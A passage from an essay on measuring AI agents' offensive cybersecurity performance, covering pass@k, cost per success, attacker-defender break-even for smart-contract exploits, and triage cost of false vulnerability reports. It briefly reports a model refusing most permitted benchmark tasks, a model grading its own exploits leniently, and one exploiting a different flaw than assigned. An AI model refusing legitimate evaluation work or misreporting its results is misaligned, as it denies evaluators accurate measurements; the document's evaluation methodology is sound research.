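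The effect of the cap depends on the model. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points from the higher cap, while GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 because it had solved most of its challenges for less than $0.80. A ranking at a single cap may therefore depend as much on the cap as on the models.

A low cost per success does not always mean that an agent is capable. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost in the main comparison, $0.42 per solved challenge, but it solved only 9.4% of the challenges. It refused 106 of 117 attempts, and refusals cost almost nothing. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the evaluators' account, it solved 87.2%, although Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may have changed. Evaluators should report the success rate next to the cost.

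Building a working exploit for complex software costs far more than solving a Cybench challenge. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about $147 per task for GPT-5.6 on ExploitGym. The paper's own system, which runs several agents in parallel on the open-weight model GLM-5.2, cost $4.80 per task. It solved 79 of the 225 tasks attempted, which implies $4.80 / 0.35, or about $14 per success. But the paper also reports 18.94 successes per $1,000, or about $53 each. The two figures can agree only if they cover different tasks or count different costs. Readers can run this check on any publication that gives a cost per attempt and a success rate.

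### Break-even for attackers and defenders

Gervais and Zhou asked what happens when attackers and defenders scan new smart contracts with the same agent. They assumed that a scan costs $3, that one contract in 1,000 is exploitable, and that each side wins the race to a flaw half the time. Finding one exploitable contract then takes $3,000 of scanning, and winning one race takes $6,000. An attacker keeps the full value of the exploit, so they break even when it is worth $6,000. A defender who reports the flaw for a reward of 10% breaks even only at $60,000. With b for the reward's share of the exploit value,

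attacker's break-even value = 2c / v

defender's break-even value = 2c / (bv)

If only one contract in 100,000 is exploitable, the values rise to $600,000 and $6 million. The gap also compounds, because a $100,000 exploit pays for about 33,000 further scans and a $10,000 reward pays for only 3,300.

The formulas leave out p, which amounts to assuming that a scan always finds the flaw. In Gervais and Zhou's tests, o3-pro succeeded in 54% of attempts. At that rate, the attacker's break-even value is about $11,000 if both sides miss the same flaws, and about $7,600 if they miss different ones, because the attacker then sometimes finds a flaw the defender missed. The defender's break-even value is ten times as high in each case.

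The tenfold disadvantage applies to defenders who earn only rewards. A contract's owner could lose the full value of an exploit, and can scan the contract before launch, when there is no race with attackers. With the same $3 scan, 0.1% incidence and 54% success rate, a scan is worthwhile for an owner once the contract holds about $5,500. Gervais and Zhou's result is a good argument for larger rewards, but it does not show that automated scanning favors attackers in general.

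The GPT-5 sweep would have lost money if a rival had reached half of the flaws first, because the cost per success would have doubled to $3,476, against revenue of $1,847. The agent did have rivals. Four days after it found the second flaw, a real attacker exploited that flaw and took about $1,000. An independent researcher rescued the money exposed by the first flaw.

The success rate on new targets may also be much lower than on benchmarks. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 thefts that happened after all the models were released. None of the 110 combinations of agent and theft produced a profitable exploit, although the best agent detected 65% of the flaws. If each combination had one attempt, the average success rate could still be as high as 2.7%, so an exploit would cost at least 37 times as much as an attempt, even when every target is vulnerable.

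Part of the gap between this result and SCONE-bench probably comes from the setup. SCONE-bench gave its agents a million coins, details of the contract in the prompt and a tool for finding the best trades. Peng and colleagues' agents had to collect the information and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. They were also tested in February and March 2026, before several stronger models were released. For an evaluator, this means that p and the cost per success depend heavily on how much of the attack the test environment does for the agent.

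### What these costs omit

Most published figures cover only the fees for using the model. Kassianik and colleagues leave out servers, storage and the time of human analysts. Gervais and Zhou list hardware and human triage among the costs missing from their economic model. The cost of building the agent is also missing, and it can determine whether an attack is profitable. If the software for the GPT-5 sweep had cost $20,000 to write, an attacker earning $218 per sweep would have needed more than 90 sweeps to recover that cost.

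An attacker with a working exploit may still need starting capital, have to hide the proceeds, and risk arrest. Stolen tokens can lose value before the thief sells them, and the amount of money in a contract changes from day to day. The first flaw in the sweep was worth about $2,500 in October 2025 but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June.

Other omissions make attacks look more expensive than they are. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware pays no provider fees. An exploit for widely installed software can work on many victims but has to be found only once. Some attackers are not after money. An intelligence agency that wants access to one organization may accept a cost per success that no criminal would, so a break-even value in dollars does not limit its k.

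Human review matters most when the agent produces a list of suspected flaws instead of an exploit that a simulation has confirmed. The c in both formulas should then include the time someone spends reviewing each report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

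## Price the work of filtering false positives

Sean Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (May 2025) describes an experiment that shows how much reading it can take to separate real findings from false ones. Heelan, a security researcher, tested OpenAI's o3 on the Linux kernel's file-sharing server, where he had already found one flaw by hand. In some circumstances, the server keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it.

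Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing this flaw and asked it to look for flaws of that type. He told it to report nothing rather than risk a false positive. The model had no tools and could not run the code. Of 100 attempts, eight found the known flaw and 66 reported no flaw, while 28 reports were false positives. The counts total 102, possibly because some attempts produced more than one report.

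Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, covering every command the server handles. Only one attempt in 100 found the known flaw. But while reading the other outputs, he found a report of a similar, real flaw that he had not known about. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1:50. That matches two real reports in 100 attempts, so his ratio may include attempts that reported nothing.

o3 gets full marks at pass@100 for the known flaw in both tests. That score leaves out the work of separating eight real reports from 28 false ones in one test, and of finding the single real report in the output of 100 attempts in the other. A grader that looks only for the known flaw would also have marked a report of the new flaw as a failure.

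### The precision of accepted reports

Precision is the share of reported findings that are real. It equals the ceiling on verified best-of-k, with a and f again standing for the shares of correct and wrong outputs that the check accepts:

precision = pa / (pa + (1 - p)f)

In Heelan's smaller test, the only check was o3's own decision whether to report a flaw. It reported one in 28 of the 92 wrong attempts (about 30%), so 8 of its 36 reports were correct, a precision of 22%.

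Another 100 attempts would add roughly eight real reports and 28 false ones, so precision would stay at 22%. Only a better check or a better agent can raise it. The table shows how strict the check has to be, assuming it accepts every correct output.

| Share of wrong outputs accepted (f) | Precision at p = 0.08 | Precision at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 3% |
| 10% | 47% | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 50% |
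| 0.1% | 99% | 91% |

A check that accepts 1% of wrong outputs is good enough for most purposes at p = 0.08. At p = 0.01, roughly o3's rate on the larger body of code, about half of the outputs it accepts are wrong.

### The cost of a distinct finding

With triage included and repeated reports of the same flaw counted once,

cost per distinct real finding = (attempt costs + reports × triage cost) / distinct real findings

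Suppose that reading one report and deciding whether it is real costs $100. Reading the 36 reports from Heelan's smaller test would then cost $3,600. Eight of the reports are real, but they all describe the same flaw, so the test produced one distinct finding. If each of the 100 attempts cost $1, the total cost of that finding would be $3,700. The formula c/p would give $12.50, because it ignores triage and counts every repeat as a success.

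Someone who needs only one flaw can read the 36 reports in random order and stop at the first real one. That takes about four reports on average ((36 + 1) / (8 + 1) = 4.1) and costs about $410. Reading all 36 costs $3,600 and is necessary only to be sure that no real flaw was missed.

Grouping similar reports before reading them also saves money. If every false report made a different claim, there were 29 claims to check, and grouping saves $700. It saves more if the model repeated its mistakes. An evaluator might go further and read only the claims that recur, expecting a real flaw to be reported more than once. That would have worked well in the smaller test, where the real flaw turned up eight times, but in the larger test it would probably have thrown out both real flaws, since one attempt found the known flaw and Heelan mentions only one report of the new one.

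Repeated reports can still be useful. Heelan had proposed a fix for the flaw he found by hand, and he realized it was insufficient when he read o3's report on the new flaw. When he went back to the earlier reports, some contained the same mistake and others did not. He doubted he would have read them all carefully enough to notice, given how many were false.

### What a working verifier changes

A reader of Heelan's post objected that language models do not understand code. Heelan replied that this does not matter if some mechanism can verify solutions, because it will filter out the bad ones even if the model produces "99% nonsense".

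The formulas support him when the check is nearly perfect. If f is zero, nobody reads a false report, and an agent with p = 0.01 and a $1 attempt costs $100 in computing per success, plus the cost of reading the real reports. But f has to be small relative to p. If 99% of reports are nonsense, an f of 1% means that about half of the accepted reports are false.

The check must also accept real findings. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the code-scanning company Semgrep, notes that keeping only the findings for which a model can build a working exploit discards real flaws that it cannot exploit. This kind of filter would probably discard Heelan's new flaw, which depends on the timing of two connections to the server, so a test that tries to trigger it may well fail. If a check accepts only half of the correct outputs, the computing cost per success doubles.

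To validate findings in Anthropic's search for unknown flaws with Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues asked each agent for a proof of concept along with its report. For memory flaws, they relied on AddressSanitizer, the crash detector used in Naptime. When they sent the developers of Firefox 112 flaws found by the older Claude Opus 4.6, the developers confirmed every one. The 95% upper bound on the share of false positives among reports of that kind is therefore 2.6%.

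A confirmed crash may still be trivial, so Carlini and colleagues gave each report to a final Mythos Preview agent and asked it to confirm that the flaw was "real and interesting". This step removed valid flaws that would affect almost nobody.

The professional reviewers who checked the most severe findings agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level of it on 98%. The 89% measures agreement on severity, not precision, because a report can describe a real flaw and still have the wrong rating.

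Human review was slow. When Anthropic published the results in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that they might eventually have to relax their review requirements. The near-perfect check also doesn't work for logic flaws, because they cause no crash.

A second model is a much weaker filter for false positives than a crash detector. Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 435 C functions with known flaws and, separately, the patched version of each. When the model had to justify each finding in detail, it found 27.6% of the flaws and reported at least one flaw in 37.7% of the patched functions. Adding a judge agent to review its findings raised these rates to 28.5% and 43.2%, so the judge did not reduce false positives.

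The judge also made results less stable. Over three attempts, the model found 36.8% of the flaws at least once but only 19.1% every time. Some findings in patched functions may be real flaws that the patch did not address, so 43.2% is an upper limit on false alarms. Walker's employer, ZeroPath, sells vulnerability-detection software, so it has an interest in showing that a model alone is not enough.

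### False reports at project scale

Flaws are easier to find when a tool is pointed at a function known to contain one. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead tested tools on 24 current open-source projects and modules whose flaws nobody knew in advance. They ran five specialized tools built on language models, four traditional code analyzers, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (not the 2021 model of the same name).

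Most warnings were false. Among the specialized tools, the false share ranged from 79% to 100% across tools and models. Codex had the lowest share, at 9% on C and C++ code and 32% on Java, while Claude Code's was 74% and 82%. The table combines both languages and adds the cost of triage, again assuming $100 per report.

| | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 44 | 131 |
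| Judged false | 9 | 103 |
| Judged real | 35 | 28 |
| Model cost per warning | $2.93 | $1.77 |
| Model cost per real finding | $3.69 | $8.29 |
| Cost per real finding, including triage | $129 | $476 |

Claude Code costs less than Codex per warning but almost four times as much per real finding. Triage makes up 97% of the total cost for Codex, so even free computing would barely change the comparison. A benchmark of known flaws would also have ranked Claude Code ahead, since it found 192 of the 265 that Li and colleagues collected and Codex found 165.

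Codex apparently checked more before it reported anything. It used its tools about 32 times per warning, compared with 21 for Claude Code. Checking during the attempt costs a few dollars at most, which is worth paying if it saves a person from reading a false report.

In the study, examining 355 warnings by hand took more than 150 person-hours, or about 25 minutes each, although that includes working out why the false ones were wrong. At $100 an hour, that is about $42 per warning, which would lower the figures in the last row of the table to about $57 and $206. At that rate, a thousand reports would take one person more than 400 hours.

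One weakness of these figures is that Codex first judged which warnings were real, including its own. People then checked 621 of its labels and agreed with 94%. They sampled up to five warnings with each verdict for each tool and project, which should have covered nearly all of the few warnings Codex reported. Another weakness is that Li and colleagues ran each tool only once, so we can't tell how the number of distinct findings grows with more attempts.

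Triage cost per report can also vary. CodeQL, a traditional analyzer, produced 6,345 warnings on the multimedia project GPAC. Of these, 4,827 arose because GPAC's programmers skip a safety check where the function they call already guarantees a safe result. A reader who understands this can dismiss thousands of warnings at once. The formula should therefore count each group of reports that one decision can settle as a single report.

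### The dispute over small models

The dispute over AISLE's results is largely about f. Within a week of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, people were debating whether cheap models could do the same work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort gave small or inexpensive models code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort founded AISLE, which sells a competing system. All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the file server of the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

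Fort gave the models the function that contained the flaw and some context, and for other flaws he included hints about what to consider. He acknowledges that the results are therefore an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unguided search. Only one model worked out the full explanation of the harder OpenBSD flaw.

After Fort published the results, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the patched version of the FreeBSD function. Fort then tested six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 attempts on the vulnerable code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 attempts on the patched code. Most of the false reports wrongly claimed that a length value could be negative. Three models made a false report in every attempt on the patched code, so a claim that recurs across attempts is not necessarily true.

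A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw" rather than finding it in a haystack. When a model scans a whole program, p in the precision formula becomes v, the share of functions that are vulnerable. With a = 1, f = 12/18 and one vulnerable function in 1,000, only about one report in 670 would be real. The value of f is probably lower on ordinary code, which resembles vulnerable code less closely than a patched function does, but even at f = 1%, ten of every 11 reports would be false.

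Semgrep tested the same two flaws with five models, including three from leading developers, making eight attempts with each. Given the whole file, no model explained either flaw fully. Claude Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight attempts, but only after naming a wrong one. A grader who accepts any mention would score this 7 out of 8, and one who accepts only the main finding would score it 0. The higher score leaves out the work of reading past the wrong answer.

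Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight attempts when given only the relevant function. This supports Fort's claim that narrowing the search is much of the work of finding a flaw, although Semgrep concludes overall that discovery is much harder than confirming a known result.

Other tests of whole files gave better results. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, and that Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one, for under $30 per file. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Vidoc ran the models inside a coding agent, which may partly explain why they did better than with Semgrep's simple prompts.

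Fort answered the criticism with an automated scanner that examines every file and puts each finding through several rounds of review by the same cheap model. *System Over Model* reports results for three models from his earlier test. Their false alarms about the known flaw in patched code fell from 4 of 9 attempts to 1 of 9, but their detections in vulnerable code also fell, from 9 of 9 to 6 of 9. The counts are small and the models saw different amounts of code in the two tests, but this is the usual trade-off between f and a.

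Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. The model fees for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all of the tests came to under $100. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. He ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. At $100 per finding, reviewing those 30 to 40 would cost $3,000 to $4,000, more than 30 times the model fees, and reviewing 300 would cost $30,000. The scan shows that a cheap model can find new flaws, but the total cost depends on how many findings someone reviews, and nobody knows how many real flaws were further down the list.

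In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar reran Fort's scanner at lower cost, using two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Both models seemed to miss the known flaw at first, but a repeated attempt found it, which counts as a success under pass@2. However, the scanner also let through so many false positives that the real finding was buried among them.

Comparisons of precision also need the same judge for every model. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked 17 setups by the share of one type of access-control flaw that each found, and Mythos came 15th. Semgrep cautions that a language model judged the Mythos results while fixed matching rules judged the others, and that the Mythos setup was looking for many types of flaw at once. Part of the ranking may therefore reflect the difference in judges.

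### Who pays for the false reports

An attacker can throw away any report that looks doubtful. Suppose that in Heelan's smaller test, an attacker adds a check that accepts half of the real reports and 1% of the wrong outputs. That leaves about five reports from 100 attempts, four of them real, and reading them costs $500 instead of $3,600. The attacker still finds the flaw because several of the remaining reports describe it. The check would miss a flaw that appears in only one report half the time, which may not matter to an attacker who needs just one way in. A defender who uses the same check would leave those missed flaws in the software, where someone else could find them.

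Filtering therefore takes attackers less work, so an evaluator who estimates their costs should not assume that they read everything. It also takes less work for a defender who scans their own code than for a maintainer who receives reports from strangers. The defender can set the filter, run tests and remember which claims were false. The maintainer has to read each report because any of them might be real.

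The project pays to check each report, not the person who sends it. If someone makes 100 attempts at $1 each and forwards all 36 resulting reports without reading them, they spend $100 and the project spends $3,600. A reward for real flaws strengthens the incentive to send unchecked reports. If one of the 36 reports describes a real flaw and earns a $500 reward, the sender makes a $400 profit and the project spends $4,100 in total.

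Fort writes that noise ended the bug bounty for curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. The bounty paid outsiders for reports of security flaws. But AI tools have also found real flaws in curl, including five that AISLE reported before Mythos Preview appeared.

According to an online comment by Fort, Mythos Preview's scan of curl produced one low-severity flaw and four false positives. That is a precision of 20%, although five reports are too few to estimate a rate. Reading the five reports would cost $500 at the assumed price, a small sum for a project of this importance. Fort adds that AISLE later found six flaws that Mythos Preview had missed. He has a commercial interest in the comparison, but each of the six received an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws.

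The contrast with Firefox, where all 112 reports were real, shows that evaluators cannot assume precision measured on one project will hold for another. The Firefox reports came from a different model and concerned memory flaws that a sanitizer could confirm. Precision also tends to fall as a project improves, because fixes remove real flaws but leave the harmless code that triggers false reports. If a tool flags every vulnerable function and 1% of harmless ones, half of its reports are real when one function in 100 is vulnerable, but only about 9% are real once maintainers have fixed nine-tenths of the flaws.

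## Report the result and check one that others report

The choice between metrics depends mostly on whether the attacker can retry without penalty and whether they have a verifier that can identify the correct output with little effort.

| | Cheap verifier | No cheap verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Retries are free | Pass@k, with k as large as the attacker's budget and payoff justify | Verified best-of-k, using the check the attacker would really have, plus the cost of triage |
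| A failure ends the attack | Pass@1 | Pass@1, as an upper limit |

The top left cell applies to an attacker who has a copy of the target and can see at once whether an exploit works. The top right cell applies to an agent that returns a list of suspected flaws.

In the bottom row, an attacker whose verifier works only on the live target learns the result too late for it to help. If the attacker can run the check on a copy first, the evaluator should score the offline stage with pass@k and the delivery with pass@1. In the bottom right cell, pass@1 is an upper limit because the attacker may not recognize a success.

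Many targets fall between the two rows because defenders notice some failures. For these targets, the evaluator needs d, the chance that a failed attempt ends the attack, and the formula for S given earlier. If nobody has measured d, it is better to report S for a low and a high value of d than to pick one.

An alarm stops the attacker before they succeed, and so does a wrong output that they accept as correct. If the verifier accepts every correct output, d and f have the same effect in the formulas. A verifier that accepts one wrong output in ten then lowers the attacker's chance of success as much as defenders who catch one failure in ten.

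### A worked evaluation

Suppose an evaluator chooses ten tasks in advance and runs an agent 20 times on each, at $4 per attempt. The agent succeeds 14 times on task A, twice on task B, once on task C and never on the other seven. That makes 17 successes in 200 attempts, for $800.

| Task | Successes in 20 attempts | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
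| B | 2 | 10% | 76% | 100% |
| C | 1 | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Each of the other seven | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | 1.7 | 8.5% | 22.6% | 30% |

The pass@10 column uses the unbiased estimator. Task A has only six failures, so any ten of its attempts include a success. A random group of ten attempts at Task C includes its single success half the time. Putting the average pass@1 of 8.5% into the simple formula would give 59% at k = 10, more than twice the right answer.

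The cost is $800 / 17, or $47 per success, and $800 / 3, or $267 per task solved. The $47 figure includes 14 successes on task A, although an attacker needs only one. An attacker who stopped at the first success on each task would make about 159 attempts and pay about $212 per task solved. Most of the total, $560, would go to the seven unsolved tasks.

Each kind of attacker needs a different number from this evaluation.

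- An attacker who gets one attempt succeeds on 8.5% of the tasks on average. The rate is 70% on task A and probably close to zero on most of the others, so the average describes someone whose target could be any of the ten.
- An attacker with offline copies and a good verifier solves 30% of the tasks with 20 attempts at each, or 22.6% with ten.
- An attacker with offline copies and no verifier is back at 8.5% if they pick one output at random. They could instead pay someone to read all 200 outputs. At $100 each, that brings the cost to $6,933 per task solved.

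An attacker whose check accepts every correct output and 10% of the wrong ones falls in between. If the true success rates equal the observed ones, this attacker's verified best-of-20 is 18%. They get an accepted output on about nine of the ten tasks, but fewer than two of those outputs are correct. By the same arithmetic, an attacker with a perfect verifier also has an 18% success rate if they make up to 20 attempts against defenders who catch one failure in ten.

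The evaluator should also report how uncertain the figures are. Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a p of up to 14%, so the seven zeros are weak evidence about whether an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts would succeed. The standard error of pass@1 would be about 2 percentage points if all 200 attempts were alike, but task A supplied 14 of the 17 successes, and another set of ten tasks might not include one like it. Treating the ten tasks as a sample from a larger population gives a standard error of about 7 points.

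Publishing the successes and attempts for each task lets readers calculate pass@k for any k up to 20, which they cannot do from an average. Beyond these counts, the report needs to state only how the evaluator chose the tasks, what the grader checked, the limit on each attempt, the total spending and the number of refusals.

For agents that return lists of findings, Conde and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over single runs, and then the distinct flaws found across all k runs. An agent with a moderate score per run may still be very useful if each run finds something new. Conde and colleagues also recommend reporting precision, duplicate reports, run time and cost. They warn that when an evaluator can do only a few runs, a statistically insignificant difference between two agents should not be taken as evidence that the agents are equally good.

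### How developers and institutes report attempts

Developers often report attempts differently across benchmarks, even within one document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of V8 flaws, with five attempts pooled per flaw. The agent keeps every flag it earned in any attempt, and it gets full credit for a flaw if it runs its own code in any of them.

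On SRE-Bench, a test of understanding programs without their source code, OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4. The test has 262 program files built from 19 privately written programs. For pass@4, OpenAI adds up the tokens from all four attempts, including failed ones. Astra scored 99.2% on pass@4, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.7%. Their pass@1 scores were 88.0% and 55.9%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

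These pairs of scores show why a report should include both pass@1 and pass@k. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 55.9% chance of solving each file, its pass@4 would be 96%. Its actual pass@4 of 68.7% implies that about seven in ten of its failed attempts were on files it did not solve in any of the four attempts. More attempts would probably help it much less than its pass@1 suggests.

OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded on ten of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, an internal test, and GPT-5.6 Sol on one, but doesn't say how many attempts each model had. Astra's 45.5% success rate could therefore be a pass@1 or a pass@10.

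Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports more per-attempt results. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 made ten attempts per flaw, each limited to 300 turns. In five of the ten, software told the model to keep going if it stopped early without a full exploit. The model earned an average of 11.80 of the 16 flags without this prompting and 12.61 with it. Overall, 222 of the 410 attempts ended in a full exploit.

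On a test that starts from known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts (98%). Further attempts could raise that rate by at most two points, so the choice of k hardly matters. Anthropic is less clear about its OSS-Fuzz test, which covers about 830 entry points into open-source programs. It reports that Mythos 5.1 got the top score on 17 "targets", but that two older models got it in 13 and 4 "trials". A reader cannot tell whether several successes on the same target count once.

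| Evaluation | Attempts per task | What the score counts | Limit or spending reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | 5 | Flags pooled over all attempts | Reasoning-effort setting |
| OpenAI, SRE-Bench | 4 | Pass@1 and pass@4 | Output tokens, added up over all attempts |
| OpenAI, Sandbox Bench | Not stated | Targets solved | Not stated |
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | 10, in two conditions | Average flags per attempt, full exploits, and flags pooled over three attempts | 300 turns per attempt |
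| Anthropic, Firefox | 5 | Share of all attempts that succeeded | Not stated |

AISI reports its results in two forms. For its 95 narrow tasks, it gives an average pass rate, which is a kind of pass@1. On the hardest of these tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch. For its network ranges, AISI gives the number of complete attacks out of ten attempts. The raw count is more useful because a reader can derive both pass@1 and pass@k from it. News coverage tends to turn it into a pass@10. For example, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 "cracks" the range, based on two successes in ten attempts.

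The two forms can also make progress look different. On the long attack scenarios of CyScenarioBench, Irregular found that Astra succeeded at least once on nine of ten scenarios and in 59% of attempts on average. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least once on six and averaged 27%. Astra's score is 1.5 times Sol's on the first measure and more than twice Sol's on the second. The first measure cannot rise above ten, so it will soon stop distinguishing between models.

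*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent up to three attempts per task on 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It lists the token cost beside each success rate. Its custom agent running OpenAI's o3 used $368 worth of tokens searching for flaws and found none, a result that a table of costs per success would leave out.

### Two scores with different k

OpenAI's 100% for Astra on ExploitBench and Anthropic's 74% for Mythos 5.1 (11.80 flags out of 16) are not directly comparable, even though the benchmark has the same 41 flaws in both cases. The 100% pools the best of five attempts, while the 74% is the average of single attempts.

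How much difference this makes depends on how the successes are spread across the flaws. Mythos 5.1 achieved a full exploit in 54% of its attempts, counting both conditions. If it had the same 54% chance on every flaw, it would fully exploit 98% of them at least once in five attempts. If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, five attempts would still give 54%. The pooled score comparable to Astra's could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 98%, and the published totals do not narrow that range.

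Anthropic also publishes a pooled score, but it pools only three attempts, picked at random from the five in each condition, possibly because Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts in their original comparison. An agent with a 30% chance of a full exploit on every flaw would succeed on 66% of them in three attempts and on 83% in five. noze lists ExploitBench scores of 100% for Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for a Claude model in one row. If the Claude score pools three attempts, much of the gap between it and GPT-5.6 Sol's score could come from the number of attempts.

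Even scores from one developer may not be comparable over time. OpenAI says it changed its ExploitBench scoring after the GPT-5.6 Sol card to match the public leaderboard more closely, and that the change raised scores slightly.

The limits on an attempt matter in the same way as k. On ExploitGym, OpenAI limits tokens but not time, while Anthropic reports results for limits of two and six hours. Lee and Brumley note that models differed about eightfold in how many turns they completed within ExploitGym's two-hour limit. Scores under a time limit therefore partly measure the speed of the provider's servers, and Lee and Brumley limited turns instead.

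### A checklist for published claims

A reader can test most published claims with seven questions. The ten-task evaluation shows how much the headline result can change when one of these questions is left unanswered.

- **What is k?** The same 200 attempts support a headline of 8.5% or 30%. The reader also needs to know what counts as one attempt. In OpenAI's test on a hardened browser, Astra worked for 29 hours before its first success and could use up to 64 subagents. A single attempt of that kind may contain many retries.
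- **What is n?** If the evaluator had stopped after ten attempts per task, the share of tasks solved could have been 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on which ten came first. The chances are about 12%, 50% and 38%. With k = n, a reader who sees only one of these figures has no sign of how easily it could have been another.
- **Who verified the successes?** If the grader was wrong about task C's only success, pass@20 falls from 30% to 20%, while pass@1 falls only from 8.5% to 8%. On ExploitGym, Anthropic uses the model under test as the judge of whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. A model that is lenient about its own work would inflate the score. The browser exploit in OpenAI's test first worked on a build that, as experts later found, lacked some of the defenses in the public release. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt it to that release.
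- **Did the evaluator choose the tasks before or after seeing results?** Dropping the seven unsolved tasks would raise pass@1 to 28% and pass@20 to 100%, and cut the cost per success to $14. Old tasks can mislead as well. OpenAI warns that its ExploitBench result may be inflated because Astra had learned about past flaws in training. In one case, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different known one and used that instead. On a new set of flaws disclosed after its training data ended, Astra scored 39.0%, according to noze, although that figure may count only full exploits.
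- **What did all the attempts cost together?** The 17 successful attempts cost $68, so an evaluator could truthfully write that each working exploit cost $4 to produce. The real bill was $800. Relative costs need the same care. Irregular's estimate that Astra's successes cost about a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's assumes that both models charge the same price per token.
- **Do refusals count as failures?** GPT-5.6 Sol's 9.4% on Cybench was so low because Kassianik and colleagues counted its refusals as failures. The model solved all 11 of the attempts it did not refuse, so leaving out the refusals would have given 100%. The first number describes what an ordinary customer could get from the model that day. The second says little about its ability, because the tasks it agreed to attempt may have been the easier ones. Refusals also depend on the software around the model: Zhang and colleagues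 saw o3 refuse 14.1% of the time in OpenAI's Codex program and 0.37% of the time in their own agent. Technical errors raise the same issue. Kassianik and colleagues counted six connection and server errors against the model MiniMax M3, which scored 76.5%, and would have scored about 81% without them.
- **How many reports did someone discard?** Suppose the agent in the worked example also submitted a convincing but false report in 10% of its failed attempts. It would produce about 35 reports, of which 17 are real and describe only three different flaws. An evaluator who reads them all and publishes the three has spent $3,500 on triage at $100 per report, and the published list shows no sign of it. Discarded reports may also include real flaws, so Conde and colleagues recommend that experts regularly review the reports that match nothing on the grader's list of known flaws.
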